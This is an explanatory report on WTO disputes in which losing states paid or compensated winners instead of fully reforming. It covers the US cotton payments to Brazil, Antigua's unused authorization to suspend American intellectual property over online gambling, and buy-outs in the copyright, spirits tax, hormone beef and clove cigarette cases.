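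Critics in Washington called the arrangement a subsidy to Brazilian farmers that let the United States keep subsidizing its own. In February 2011 Representative Ron Kind proposed an amendment to forbid the payments to Brazil, which the House of Representatives rejected by 246 votes to 183. In May the House Appropriations Committee adopted two further proposals. One would have banned the payments and given the $147.3 million to a nutrition programme for women and children. The other would have recovered the same sum from American cotton growers by cutting their direct payments. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee had both removed on a point of order.

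Kind tried again on 16 June 2011 and won by 223 votes to 197. In the same debate Representative Jeff Flake proposed to stop spending on marketing loans, counter-cyclical payments and cotton storage. Members from cotton districts opposed him, and his amendment failed on a voice vote. So the House voted to stop paying Brazil but keep the subsidies, which would have invited the retaliation that the payments were meant to prevent. Neither the Senate's bill nor the final law in November included the ban on payments.

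The payments stopped in October 2013, before Congress had passed a new farm bill or the dispute had been settled, which were the two agreed end points. In September the department had cited automatic federal budget cuts and reduced that month's instalment by 5 per cent of the annual total, leaving $4.9 million. The agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, said his authority to pay had expired on 1 October, partly because the president's budget proposal had excluded the money. The newsletter *Inside U.S. Trade* had reported in August that experts considered this claim untrue.

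The Congressional Research Service puts the total paid by then at nearly $496 million, but it assumes that monthly payments began in May 2010. A Department of Agriculture spokesman put it at $505.5 million, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Total cotton payments over $800 million* (2014). His figure is better because the first payment of $34.3 million, 38 full instalments and the last payment of $4.9 million add up to about $505.7 million.

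### The settlement of October 2014

President Obama signed the new farm bill on 7 February 2014, and the Framework expired. Brazil was dissatisfied with the bill. On 19 February its council of trade ministers recommended requesting a new WTO compliance panel, and the next day the government offered to negotiate first. The two governments reached a settlement on 1 October. USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014) quotes Vilsack as saying that, without the settlement, American businesses could have faced hundreds of millions of dollars in increased tariffs every year.

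USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014) opens by requiring the United States to transfer $300 million to the Institute within 21 days. That was slightly more than two years of instalments, and the United States had already missed one year.

Section II lists 14 permitted uses, which also apply to whatever remained of the earlier payments. The uses include pest control, storage and ginning equipment, new plant varieties, training, compliance with labour laws, market information, better methods of grading cotton, and infrastructure that serves only cotton. Brazilian institutions could now do research, provided they worked with the US Department of Agriculture or an American university or research foundation. The money could again support cotton projects in other developing countries. If someone misused it, Brazil had to take "appropriate measures"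 but did not have to return any money to the United States.

The audit rules in Section III are strict for a payment from the losing side to the winner. The Institute had to publish a description of each activity in English within 30 days of approving or paying for it, and to hire recognized outside auditors. Brazil had to send Washington a report twice a year giving the amount, purpose and recipient of every disbursement, and to give notice before changing the Institute's by-laws. A winner that retaliates does not have to report its gains to the loser in this way.

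Section IV barred the United States from using GSM-102 to guarantee loans of more than 18 months, and required fees to cover the programme's long-term costs and losses. A guarantee of between 12 and 18 months had to cost at least 90 per cent of the rate that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes for government-backed export credit to the country concerned, and one of exactly 18 months at least 95 per cent. The compliance panel had used the same OECD rates to show that the old fees were too low, so the new minimums were close to the panel's benchmark but below it. Under Section V, Brazil received a report on the programme twice a year.

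In Section VI, Brazil promised not to start new WTO cases over GSM-102 as long as the programme meets the conditions in Section IV. It also promised not to bring cases over cotton support, including marketing loans and the new crop insurance, until 30 September 2018, when the farm bill was due to expire. Before challenging any other American farm support during that period, Brazil had to give notice and allow informal talks.

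Under its duration clause, the memorandum ended on 30 September 2018 except for certain provisions, and Section IV is not one of them. The text therefore appears to leave the United States free to offer longer or cheaper guarantees after that date. If the United States does so, Brazil's promise not to sue over GSM-102 lapses, but the United States has not broken the memorandum.

The settlement did not resolve the legal disagreement, and Brazil still held that the subsidies were unlawful. Section X states that the settlement does not recognize the old or new American programmes as consistent with WTO rules, and does not prejudge whether the United States had implemented the rulings. The two governments repeated this when they notified the DSB of the settlement on 16 October. In the same letter, they ended the dispute, cancelled Brazil's right to retaliate under the 2009 award and ruled out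 any further compliance panel in the case.

### What Congress repealed, changed and kept

Between 2010 and 2013, the United States made cotton payments to Brazil and changed little, but that common summary of the settlement does not describe the case as a whole.

| Programme | What the United States did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Repealed it | 1 August 2006 |
| GSM-103 | Stopped taking applications, then repealed it | 1 July 2005; 18 June 2008 |
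| Supplier Credit Guarantee Program | Repealed it | 18 June 2008 |
| GSM-102 | Kept it, with higher fees and shorter loans (from 36 months to 24, then 18) | Fees from 2005; loan limits in February and October 2014 |
| Counter-cyclical payments | Repealed them | February 2014 |
| Marketing loans | Kept them, at a reduced rate for cotton | February 2014 |
| Payments to American textile mills | Created a new payment for using cotton from any country | 2008; 3 cents a pound in the 2014 farm bill |
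| Stacked Income Protection Plan (STAX) | Created it as cotton's main support | February 2014 |

The 2014 farm bill excluded cotton growers from the new income programmes open to growers of wheat, maize and other traditional crops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case* (2014). Cotton growers instead got STAX, an insurance policy that pays out when revenue falls across a whole county. Growers pay 20 per cent of the premium and the government pays the rest. Total payments from cotton insurance cannot exceed the value of the insured crop.

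STAX differs from counter-cyclical payments mainly in the price that triggers a payment. Congress had fixed the old target price at 71 cents a pound for years ahead, so growers could expect support however long the market stayed low. STAX uses prices from within the same year. If the market falls and stays low, the guarantee falls too, and growers have less reason to keep planting cotton for which there is no demand. The original panel had also declined to rule against crop insurance, because Brazil could not show that it suppressed prices significantly.

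STAX was still a subsidy. Mark Langevin, a consultant to the Brazilian cotton industry, expected it to cost the government $300 million in its first year, the same amount as the final payment to Brazil. The Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether the premium subsidy would lead growers to plant more cotton.

The payment to textile mills is the weakest of the reforms. Step 2 had broken WTO rules partly because mills received it only for using American cotton. Mills can claim its replacement for cotton from any country, so formally it does not discriminate. But the United States imports very little cotton, so nearly all the money was bound to go to purchases of American cotton. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service called this a "subtle technical loophole" that another country might challenge. By 2014 the Service described the payment as compliant with WTO rules.

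The fees for GSM-102 had been a problem. The president's budget for 2011 estimated that export credit guarantees lost between $39 million and $366 million in each year from 2005 to 2009, although the United States claimed that the programme cost nothing. Shorter loans and higher fees reduce such losses.

It is harder to say how much of this the WTO case caused. Prices for maize and soybeans had been drawing land away from cotton since 2006, and support payments fell as crop prices rose. But market conditions do not explain why Congress singled out cotton in 2014. The National Cotton Council, the industry's lobby, helped design STAX to deal with the WTO rulings. The Congressional Research Service thought it unlikely that cotton would have lost its protection against several bad years in a row without the rulings.

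### The return of price-linked payments

Congress restored that protection four years later through the Bipartisan Budget Act, which became law on 9 February 2018 and added "seed cotton" to a programme called Price Loss Coverage. Seed cotton is the harvested crop before a gin separates the fibre from the seed. The programme pays growers when the average national price of seed cotton for the year falls below a reference price, which Congress set at 36.7 cents a pound. A grower who enrols a farm in the programme cannot also insure that farm's cotton through STAX.

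Like the counter-cyclical payments, Price Loss Coverage uses a price that Congress sets in advance and pays on a farm's historical acreage, whatever the farm grows now. The WTO panels found that the counter-cyclical payments helped to suppress the world price even though they were based on historical acreage. That finding does not make the new payment unlawful, because a panel would have to measure its effect on today's market. But the new payment restored the feature that Congress had removed in 2014.

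The budget law of July 2025 went further, raising the reference price for seed cotton by 14 per cent to 42 cents a pound. It also raised the marketing loan rate for upland cotton, the main American type, to 55 cents, starting with the 2026 crop. Brazil had challenged the 52-cent rate in the 2008 farm bill as too high. After inflation, the 55-cent guarantee is worth less than the 52-cent one was during the dispute.

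Congress passed the 2018 law while Brazil's promise not to sue was still in force. It is debatable whether a promise about "current" support covered a payment that cotton growers could not receive in 2014. The promise expired in September 2018, a year before the first payments for seed cotton were due, and Brazil has been free to challenge American cotton support since then. It would have to bring a new case and prove price suppression with new evidence, and the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the vacant Appellate Body.

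### Who gained

American exporters gained most clearly from the settlement because they never faced the tariffs. The US wheat industry, whose product was on Brazil's list and which also uses GSM-102, welcomed the settlement. American cotton growers kept their old programmes for several more years. Taxpayers funded those programmes and the payments to Brazil, to which the growers contributed nothing.

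Brazil's cotton industry received $805.5 million. At the arbitrators' rate of $147.3 million a year, the harm from April 2010 to September 2014 comes to about $660 million, so Brazil got more than the award for that period. But it got nothing for the harm before 2010, and it gave up its right to sue over cotton for another four years. The Department of Agriculture's spokesman pointed out that the whole sum was less than the $829 million in retaliation that Brazil could have imposed in a single year, though retaliation would not have paid Brazil anything.

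In The Hagstrom Report's *Brazilian cotton growers declare victory in U.S. $300 million settlement* (2014), Abrapa, the growers' association, calls the 18-month limit on GSM-102 loans the most important change because it helped all of Brazilian agriculture. Abrapa valued this change above the cash, even though the cash was going to its own sector.

Brazilian growers produced a record 3.7 million tonnes of cotton fibre in the 2023/24 season, and Brazil became the world's largest exporter, according to Editora Gazeta's *Anuário Brasileiro do Algodão* (2025), a trade yearbook. The Institute's spending on equipment, pest control and training may have contributed, but showing that would require a comparison with what growers would have invested anyway.

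West African growers got far less. In May 2003 Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali (the Cotton Four), whose main merchandise export was cotton, asked WTO members to end cotton subsidies and to compensate poor producers directly until the subsidies ended. In March 2004 a WTO workshop referred compensation to development agencies and subsidies to the Doha Round, the WTO's general trade negotiations. Six years later, Baffes reported little progress on either.

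Baffes thinks the Cotton Four did not bring a case of their own because winning would hardly have helped them. They traded too little with the United States for their retaliation to hurt it, and many developing countries already charge high tariffs to raise revenue. Litigation was also expensive. Brazil had a larger market and had threatened to retaliate against patents, and it obtained the payments the Cotton Four had asked for, which were to last until the United States dealt with the subsidies.

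African growers asked for a share of the Brazilian fund. Both memoranda allowed the Institute to spend money in sub-Saharan Africa, but neither required it to. Cunha wanted the Brazilian government and private sector to share the fund, and Brazzil's report noted that he did not mention Africans. Baffes read the clause on international cooperation as recognizing in effect that the subsidies had injured other developing countries, although the clause does not mention injury. He thought the sum entirely inadequate for the 40 or so other developing countries that grow cotton.

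The reforms helped these growers more reliably than the fund did. When Congress repealed Step 2 and the counter-cyclical payments, any resulting rise in the world price automatically benefited farmers in Mali as well as in Brazil. These growers therefore gained little in the years when the United States paid Brazil and kept the programmes.

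## Why has Antigua not used its right to suspend American intellectual property?

Since January 2013 the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda ("Antigua") has had WTO permission to disregard American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, but it has never done so. The United States has neither opened its online gambling market to Antiguan companies nor paid Antigua for keeping it closed. Antigua has most likely held back because retaliation would earn it little and could cost it far more, since its economy depends heavily on the United States.

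### The gambling ban and the horseracing exception

In the late 1990s, companies in Antigua began taking bets over the internet, many from Americans. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, counts 93 licensed gambling organizations with 1,900 employees in 2001, when only tourism employed more Antiguans.

In 1998, American prosecutors charged 21 people connected with offshore betting sites under the Wire Act, a 1961 law against sending bets over telephone lines and similar networks. One of them, Jay Cohen, ran a sports betting company from Antigua. He returned to the United States to contest the charge, lost, and received a 21-month prison sentence. Mark Mendel, a lawyer in El Paso, Texas, heard about the case and concluded that the American ban broke the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Antigua hired him and filed its complaint in March 2003.

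Under the GATS, members promise market access only in the sectors they list in a schedule. The United States listed "other recreational services" in 1994, a year before the first online casino opened. It argued that it never meant to include gambling. The panel had some sympathy but held that a commitment cannot depend on what one party privately intended. In April 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that the United States had promised access, and that the Wire Act and two other federal laws violated that commitment.

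The United States also relied on a GATS exception for measures needed to protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted that the three laws were necessary for that purpose. But the exception does not cover arbitrary discrimination, and another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The defence failed only because the United States had not shown that its ban applied equally to foreign and domestic companies taking these bets.

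The United States could therefore have complied by admitting foreign companies, or perhaps by banning online racing bets for everyone. It had not changed any of the laws by the deadline of 3 April 2006. Instead, it reported that existing law prohibited interstate betting and that it was investigating possible violations by American companies. A compliance panel rejected this argument in March 2007.

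### How $3.443 billion became $21 million

Antigua asked for permission to retaliate against the United States by up to $3.443 billion a year, nearly three times its own GDP. The United States put Antigua's annual loss at $500,000. In December 2007 three arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year. Their decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), depended mainly on what the United States would have done if it had obeyed the ruling.

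Both governments agreed that Antigua's loss was the difference between its actual exports and what it would have exported if the United States had complied. Antigua assumed that compliance meant opening the whole online gambling market. The United States conceded that this would satisfy the ruling but called it "extraordinarily unrealistic", given its moral objections to gambling. It proposed assuming instead that only betting on horse races would open. Both governments also thought that a complete ban could count as compliance, which would have reduced Antigua's loss to zero, but neither asked the arbitrators to assume one.

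Two of the arbitrators accepted the American assumption. They said it had to describe only a "plausible" or "reasonable" form of compliance, not the most likely one. In their view, Antigua could not ignore the morals defence, most of which had succeeded. The only discrimination the Appellate Body had relied on concerned racing bets. American companies already took these online, so admitting foreign companies would require little change.

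*Some Comments the US-Antigua Gambling Arbitration* (2008), a post on a trade law blog, describes this test as new and doubts that earlier arbitrators had considered the losing state's policy aims. The test was generous to the United States because the award assumed a reform that the country had shown little sign of making. In 2005, the arbitrator who set the compliance deadline had already noticed that the US government seemed more inclined to confirm its prohibitions than to authorize any online betting.

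The third arbitrator disagreed, in what ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* calls a "rare dissent". The dissenter pointed out that the Appellate Body had found the three laws themselves unjustified, not just their treatment of racing, and that the United States accepted that fully opening its market would be one way to comply. It was also unclear how public morals could justify a ban on online gambling that exempted horse races. The dissenter argued that if there are several reasonable ways to comply, the winning country may choose one that produces a higher award. But the dissenter did not calculate an alternative award, and warned that fully opening the market would also have exposed Antigua to competition from American companies.

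The arbitrators had poor data. Official statistics did not record Antigua's online gambling revenue, so the arbitrators used estimates from a private consultancy, which had revised them sharply downwards during 2007. They complained of being "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". As a check, they made a second estimate from the number of jobs lost and the average revenue per employee at seven listed gambling companies.

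| Step in the calculation (average per year, 2002–06) | From revenue estimates | From jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Antigua's gambling revenue from the United States since 2001 | $304 million | $196 million |
| After removing losses to competitors in the region | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horseracing's share, taken as 11 per cent | $18 million | $14 million |
| After adding growth in American demand of 5 per cent a year | $23 million | $18 million |

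The average of the last two figures is $20.5 million, which the arbitrators rounded up to $21 million. They excluded losses to competitors because Antigua had lost business to neighbours that faced the same American laws. They used racing's share of gambling worldwide, 11 per cent, because nobody knew its share of Antigua's business.

Without the racing assumption, the two estimates would have averaged $146 million a year before any allowance for growth. That is almost the same as the $147.3 million a year that the United States later paid Brazil, but only about 4 per cent of Antigua's claim. Antigua had assumed, among other things, that it would have kept its early market share or growth rate. The arbitrators thought neither likely in a business that new companies could easily enter. *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007), another blog post, commented that the United States "must be pretty happy"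 with the result.

### Why the arbitrators allowed cross-retaliation

The breach concerned services, so Antigua had to show that retaliating in services would not be practicable or effective. It imported about $100 million of services a year from the United States, nearly five times the award, which made retaliation there at least possible. But the arbitrators accepted that it would not work, because restrictions on American telecommunications, transport or insurance companies would raise costs for Antiguans and have almost no effect on the United States. Even the United States did not suggest that Antigua restrict travel services, given the country's reliance on tourism.

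The arbitrators also found the circumstances serious enough for cross-retaliation. Antigua had few natural resources and had promoted online gambling to depend less on tourism. Its total imports from the United States, about $180 million a year, were less than 0.02 per cent of American exports.

Antigua could therefore apply the whole $21 million to American copyrights, trademarks, industrial designs, patents and trade secrets. In the cotton case, arbitrators allowed Brazil to cross-retaliate only for sums above several hundred million dollars.

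### The withdrawal of the American commitment

By then the United States was trying to remove the obligation by withdrawing its gambling commitment, a procedure it began in May 2007. Article XXI of the GATS allows this if the member negotiates a "compensatory adjustment" with the members affected. The adjustment consists of new commitments in other services, which every WTO member can use. According to Wohl, no member had previously withdrawn a commitment in response to a WTO ruling.

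Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the European Union, India, Japan and Macao claimed compensation. The United States reached agreements with Australia, Canada, the European Union and Japan. It promised to keep its markets open in warehousing (except at ports and airports), private technical testing, private research and development, and postal services for outbound international letters. These markets were already open, so the United States probably gave up little.

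Antigua made no such deal. USTR announced that Antigua and the other remaining claimants had 45 days from 17 December 2007 to seek arbitration over whether the compensation was adequate, and said it was confident of winning. Antiguan companies could in principle use the new commitments, but Antigua exported betting, so a right to run warehouses in the United States was worth little to it. A member that wins such an arbitration and is still not compensated may withdraw equivalent commitments of its own. The European Union could do real damage that way, but Antigua would have had to restrict the same service imports that the arbitrators had just found it could not usefully restrict.

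The withdrawal did not cancel the award. The European Communities had asked to join the retaliation arbitration, since it might affect their compensation claim, but the arbitrators refused because the two procedures had different legal bases and purposes. But if the withdrawal took full effect, the United States could argue that Antigua no longer had a breach to retaliate against.

### From the 2013 authorization to late 2026

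Antigua was slow to act on the award. By July 2009 its government had not introduced the legislation it would need to suspend American intellectual property rights. It continued to negotiate and did not obtain the DSB's permission until 28 January 2013. Press reports that month described a government plan for a website that would sell American films, music and software without paying the owners.

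USTR responded that this would be government-authorized theft. It warned that the plan would make a settlement less likely and drive away foreign investors, especially in technology. It also said that it had proposed solutions to help Antigua's wider economy, and that Antigua had blocked the talks with unrealistic demands. Antigua argued that nobody could call the site piracy if the WTO had authorized it, but the site never opened.

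In 2018 Antigua's ambassador, Ronald Sanders, told WTO members that his country had lost $315 million. That is $21 million a year for fifteen years, so he was counting from 2003, when Antigua filed its complaint. WTO remedies cover only the period after the compliance deadline, which reduces the total to about $250 million. By April 2026, twenty years after the deadline, the total on that basis is $420 million.

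The $21 million is a limit on what Antigua may suspend in a year. None of it is a debt in WTO law, and the arbitrators did not order the United States to pay anything. News coverage often confuses the limit with a debt. *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the United States was still refusing to pay. USTR's web page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still listed the dispute as pending in March 2026.

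In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had stopped most states from legalizing sports betting, and many states now license companies to take such bets online. Arbitrators deciding the case today would find it harder to assume that the United States would open only betting on horseracing, but Antigua's award is still based on that assumption.

### Would suspending the rights have worked?

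The value of a suspended copyright is much harder to measure than the effect of a tariff, because customs officers record the value of the goods a tariff affects. Suppose Antigua's site charged $1 for a film that costs $10 in the United States. Antigua would reach its annual limit of $21 million after 21 million downloads if each counted at the site's price, but after only 2.1 million if each counted at the American price. The copyright owner's actual loss might match neither figure, since many people who pay $1 would not have paid $10.

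The United States raised this problem in the arbitration, arguing that Antigua could not supervise its internet companies and would encourage uncontrolled piracy. It asked the arbitrators to refuse permission unless Antigua explained how it would stay within the limit. Antigua declined. The arbitrators regretted this but gave permission anyway, and said the United States could bring a new case if Antigua went over the limit. Antigua could have made measurement easier by licensing a fixed number of copies at a set price. Measurement would have been a nuisance and a source of further litigation, but it does not explain why Antigua has not retaliated at all in thirteen years.

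Finding customers would have been harder. An award of $21 million a year is about $260 for each resident of Antigua, far more than the islands were likely to spend on American films and software. The site would have needed foreign buyers, but the WTO had released only Antigua from its obligations. Other countries still had to protect American copyrights, and their courts could act against the site or its payment processors. A drug made in Antigua without the patent owner's permission would face the same obstacle in any country where the patent was in force.

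Antigua also belongs to the Berne Convention on copyright and the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks. The DSB cannot suspend obligations under either, so suspending American intellectual property rights could breach them. When Ecuador faced the same question in 2000, the arbitrators left it for Ecuador and the other parties to those treaties to resolve. This risk is probably not the main reason Antigua hasn't acted, because neither convention has a procedure like the WTO's for authorizing retaliation.

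The strongest explanation is that Antigua fears American retaliation. The United States can withdraw the tariff preferences it gives Caribbean countries if they fail to protect American copyrights, but Antigua's exports to the United States were worth only about $4.4 million a year at the time of the arbitration. Losing American tourists would hurt Antigua much more. Wohl reports that tourism generated more than half of Antigua's GDP and that a third of the tourists came from the United States. If Americans spent as much as other visitors, their spending accounted for about a sixth of GDP, or roughly $200 million a year. Losing a tenth of that would have cost Antigua about as much as the award was worth.

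Washington can also put pressure on Antigua in areas unrelated to trade. Prime Minister Gaston Browne said on his radio programme that his government had dropped its plan to support Cuba in a UN vote on the American embargo (Radio Télévision Caraibes, *Antigua-et-Barbuda modifie son vote à l'ONU sur Cuba après un avertissement*). The State Department had phoned to warn that a vote for Cuba would jeopardize talks on easing American visa restrictions for Antiguans. The call was not about gambling, but a government that gives up a vote to protect those talks is unlikely to open a site selling American films without a licence.

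Antigua may have delayed partly because it hoped for a settlement, particularly before 2013. Its permission has no expiry date, and using it might have ended the talks. But Antigua loses something by waiting, because the limit is annual and the WTO rules do not provide for carrying unused amounts forward. After so many years without an agreement, hope explains the delay less well than fear does.

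### Ecuador's unused threat and Brazil's successful one

Ecuador was the first country to win the right to cross-retaliate against intellectual property. In March 2000 arbitrators found that the European Communities' banana import rules cost Ecuador $201.6 million a year. They let it suspend some rights in sound recordings, geographical indications and industrial designs, but only after it had used up the retaliation available to it in consumer goods and wholesale services. They reasoned that a small economy dependent on imports might hurt itself more than its opponent by restricting trade, and the gambling arbitrators later adopted this argument.

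Ecuador had prepared more thoroughly than Antigua. It described to the arbitrators how government-run schemes would control the use of suspended rights. But it never put the schemes into effect, because in April 2001 it reached an understanding with the European Communities, which agreed to reform their banana rules. The threat may have helped Ecuador in those talks, but its effect is hard to separate from that of pressure from the United States, which had won its own banana case and had been imposing retaliatory tariffs on European goods since 1999.

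Brazil also had help from tariffs, in this case its own. In 2010 it threatened to impose them and to suspend patents and copyrights, and American exporters knew the date they would start losing money. Antigua could threaten only to suspend intellectual property rights, and it never announced a date.

Brazil could also profit more than Antigua from suspending American patents, because its drug makers had a large home market and did not need foreign customers. Its larger economy could better withstand American reprisals, such as losing its tariff preferences.

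The United States could also satisfy Brazil without a vote in Congress, whereas opening the gambling market would have required changing federal criminal law. But it could have paid Antigua and kept its gambling laws, as it paid Brazil and kept its cotton subsidies. Paying Antigua $21 million a year would have cost one-seventh as much as paying Brazil, so the expense was probably not the obstacle. The United States had little reason to pay because it did not expect Antigua to retaliate.

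## Where else have states paid instead of changing the condemned measure?

In at least four other disputes, a state that lost at the WTO gave the winner something of value and kept all or part of its measure, at least for a time. The United States paid cash to a European music fund in a dispute over a copyright exemption. Japan cut its tariffs on spirits, the European Union (EU) opened a beef quota, and the United States settled a case over clove cigarettes by making promises to Indonesia. Only Japan committed to a date for full reform.

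### Music in bars and shops

Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act, which Congress amended in 1998, has since let many restaurants and shops play radio and television music without paying royalties to songwriters and publishers. The EU brought a WTO case against it at the request of the Irish Music Rights Organisation, according to *Why compensation cannot replace trade retaliation in the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* (Mercurio, 2009). In June 2000 a panel found that one of the section's two exemptions broke the WTO's rules on intellectual property.

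Before anyone asked to retaliate, the two sides agreed to have the loss valued under Article 25 of the DSU, which allows arbitration by consent. In November 2001 the WTO arbitrators put the EU's loss at $1.1 million a year. Congress had not changed the law when the extended deadline passed at the end of 2001. The EU asked for permission to retaliate in January 2002, and the United States objected, which led to a second arbitration. The arbitrators suspended it in February at the request of both governments, which were negotiating.

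In June 2003 the governments notified the WTO of a temporary arrangement. The United States paid $3.3 million, covering three years at the arbitrators' rate. The period ended in December 2004, so it began around the compliance deadline in December 2001, and the payment covered no earlier losses. The money went to a fund set up by GESAC, a European group of authors' and composers' societies, rather than to songwriters for their lost royalties. According to USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, the fund was for activities of general interest to music copyright holders, such as awareness campaigns and work against online piracy.

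USTR's account records no later payment, and the exemption is still law. In April 2026 the United States told WTO members that it would continue to confer with the EU and Congress, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). By July it had reached addendum 247 to its status report. The EU replied that it would like to resolve the case as soon as possible, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. At $1.1 million a year, the years since 2004 without payment come to about $24 million. Retaliation on that scale would hardly be worth the EU's effort, which probably explains why it has not pressed the matter.

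### Japan's liquor tax

Japan taxed whisky more heavily than shochu, a traditional spirit similar to vodka. Per degree of alcohol, the tax on whisky was about four times the tax on shochu A, the better grade, and six times the tax on shochu B, the lower grade. The EU, the United States and Canada won a WTO case against this difference, and the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopted the ruling on 1 November 1996.

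Japan decided to cut the whisky tax by 58 per cent and raise the shochu taxes until the gap was 3 per cent. But the tax on shochu B had to rise to 2.4 times its old level, and Japan wanted until October 2001 to finish raising it. The EU accepted the delay in return for lower tariffs on whisky and brandy. Letters between the two sides, reproduced in the WTO's *Japan* (1997), set the tariff cut at ¥48.70 a litre from October 1998.

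The amount of the tariff cut matches the part of the shochu B tax that Japan was postponing. From October 1998, a litre of shochu B at the standard strength would be taxed ¥199.40, which is ¥48.70 less than the ¥248.10 due after the reform. In the final year, from April 2001, the tariff cut fell by half to ¥24.35, presumably because the tax gap would last for only half of that year. But whisky is stronger than shochu, so offsetting the same tax advantage per degree of alcohol would have required a cut of about ¥78 on a litre of ordinary whisky.

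The United States thought Japan's timetable was too slow and went to arbitration over the deadline. The award supported the American position, and in December 1997 Japan offered better terms. It would finish its tax changes for shochu A in May 1998 and for shochu B in October 2000, a year earlier than it had told the EU. It would also abolish its tariffs on whisky, brandy, rum, gin, vodka and liqueurs by April 2002. In the letters that the Trade Compliance Center published as *Japan Distilled Spirits Agreement (1997)* (1997), Japan called the tariff cuts "compensation for the longer implementation period".

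These tariff cuts outlasted the delay they compensated for, because the agreement has no expiry date and Japan promised not to raise the tariffs again. They also helped distillers in countries that had never sued. According to the Trade Compliance Center's *U.S.-Japan Agreement on Distilled Spirits*, an American government guide, Japan's taxes on everything except shochu B met WTO rules by May 1998. Japan gave the shochu B industry grants and an interest-free loan to ease the change. The cotton and copyright payments gave more time to a legislature that had not agreed to change anything, whereas Japan's parliament had passed its tax reform before the American deal.

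### Hormone-treated beef

The EU bans the sale of meat, including imports, from cattle given growth-promoting hormones. It lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998, and the United States and Canada began retaliating the next year. The EU later adopted a new law, which it said was based on scientific evidence. Both countries rejected that claim and kept retaliatory tariffs worth about €120 million, according to Just Food's *EU calls for WTO assessment of beef hormone rules*.

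In May 2009 the EU agreed to let in 20,000 tonnes of high-quality beef a year duty-free, rising to 45,000 tonnes in the fourth year. Existing access carried a 20 per cent duty. The beef had to come from cattle not treated with growth hormones, so the EU's ban stayed as it was. In return, the United States would drop the new tariffs it had announced that January, and would suspend the old ones once the quota reached 45,000 tonnes (USTR 2009).

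The two sides also agreed to delay any ruling on whether the EU's new law complied. Either could request a compliance panel after 18 months, but just before the panel showed them its findings, they would have to ask it to suspend work until at least the end of the fourth year.

Canada made a similar deal in March 2011. The EU added 1,500 tonnes to the quota and later another 1,700, as the European Parliament records. In return Canada suspended sanctions worth C$11.3 million a year, according to WATTAgNet's *EU, Canada announce deal to end dispute on hormone-treated beef*.

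American shipments under the larger quota reached an estimated $212 million between August 2012 and July 2013, which USTR described as nearly four times the value in the year before the deal. But WTO rules required the EU to open the quota to other suppliers. In December 2016 the United States began a proceeding that could have brought back its retaliatory tariffs.

The two sides settled that threat in 2019 by reserving part of the quota for American beef. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Union* (US Department of State, 2019) gives the United States 18,500 of the 45,000 tonnes in the first year and 35,000 from the seventh year, which began in January 2026. The total did not change, so the EU did not open its market any further. The increase for the United States came out of other exporters' share, which fell from 26,500 tonnes to 10,000.

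While the agreement lasts, the United States may not retaliate and neither side may ask for a compliance panel. The two sides must start a review by December 2029 and aim to finish it with a permanent settlement a year later. By then the interim solution will have lasted 21 years. Either side can leave earlier on six months' notice, and the United States would then regain its right to retaliate.

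### Clove cigarettes

In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Indonesia, a major producer of clove cigarettes, challenged the ban. A WTO panel agreed that the law discriminated against Indonesian clove cigarettes but rejected the claim that it restricted trade more than necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act’s Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO*.

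The United States changed neither the ban nor the menthol exemption. It told the WTO arbitrators in 2014 that it had complied by studying menthol cigarettes further and publishing a report on how they differed from clove ones. It also argued that no reasonable form of compliance would weaken the ban, so Indonesia was not entitled to retaliate.

The arbitrators never had to decide, because the governments settled on 3 October 2014, two days after the cotton settlement. In USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the United States made three promises:

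- It would give "favorable consideration" to restoring a tariff preference for Indonesian wiring harnesses for vehicles, once Congress had renewed the preference programme.
- It would not start a WTO case over Indonesia's ban on exporting mineral ores, as long as Indonesia applied the ban in the same way.
- It would not arbitrarily discriminate against Indonesian cigars in new tobacco rules.

Indonesia withdrew its request to retaliate, and the two governments told the WTO that they had resolved the dispute, although the US ban on clove cigarettes remained. Barnes Richardson's *US and Indonesia Clove Cigarette Dispute Settled* (2014) describes the United States as agreeing to admit other Indonesian tobacco products, but in the agreement itself, the United States promised only fair treatment for cigars.

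The promise about mineral ores was probably worth the most. WTO rules prohibit most export bans, so each government in effect let the other keep a measure of doubtful legality. The promise cost the American budget nothing. Other countries were not part of the deal and could still challenge either measure.

### How common are buy-outs?

| Measure | What the loser gave | Recipient | Period | Purpose | What happened to the measure |
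|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's liquor tax | Tariff cuts on spirits | All exporters of these spirits | From 1998, with no end date in the American deal | Bridge to a dated reform | Mostly equalized by May 1998; last step set for October 2000 |
| US copyright exemption | $3.3 million in cash | European music fund | December 2001 to December 2004 | Bridge, with no reform date | Unchanged in 2026 |
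| EU hormone ban | Duty-free beef quota | Beef exporters, mainly American since 2019 | From 2009 | Bridge, renewed repeatedly | Ban kept; the EU says its newer law complies |
| US cotton subsidies and credit guarantees | $805.5 million in cash | Brazilian Cotton Institute | 2010 to 2014 | Bridge, then final settlement | Partly reformed; price-linked payments returned in 2018 |
| US ban on clove cigarettes | Promises on tariffs, litigation and cigars | Indonesia | From 2014 | Final settlement | Ban kept |

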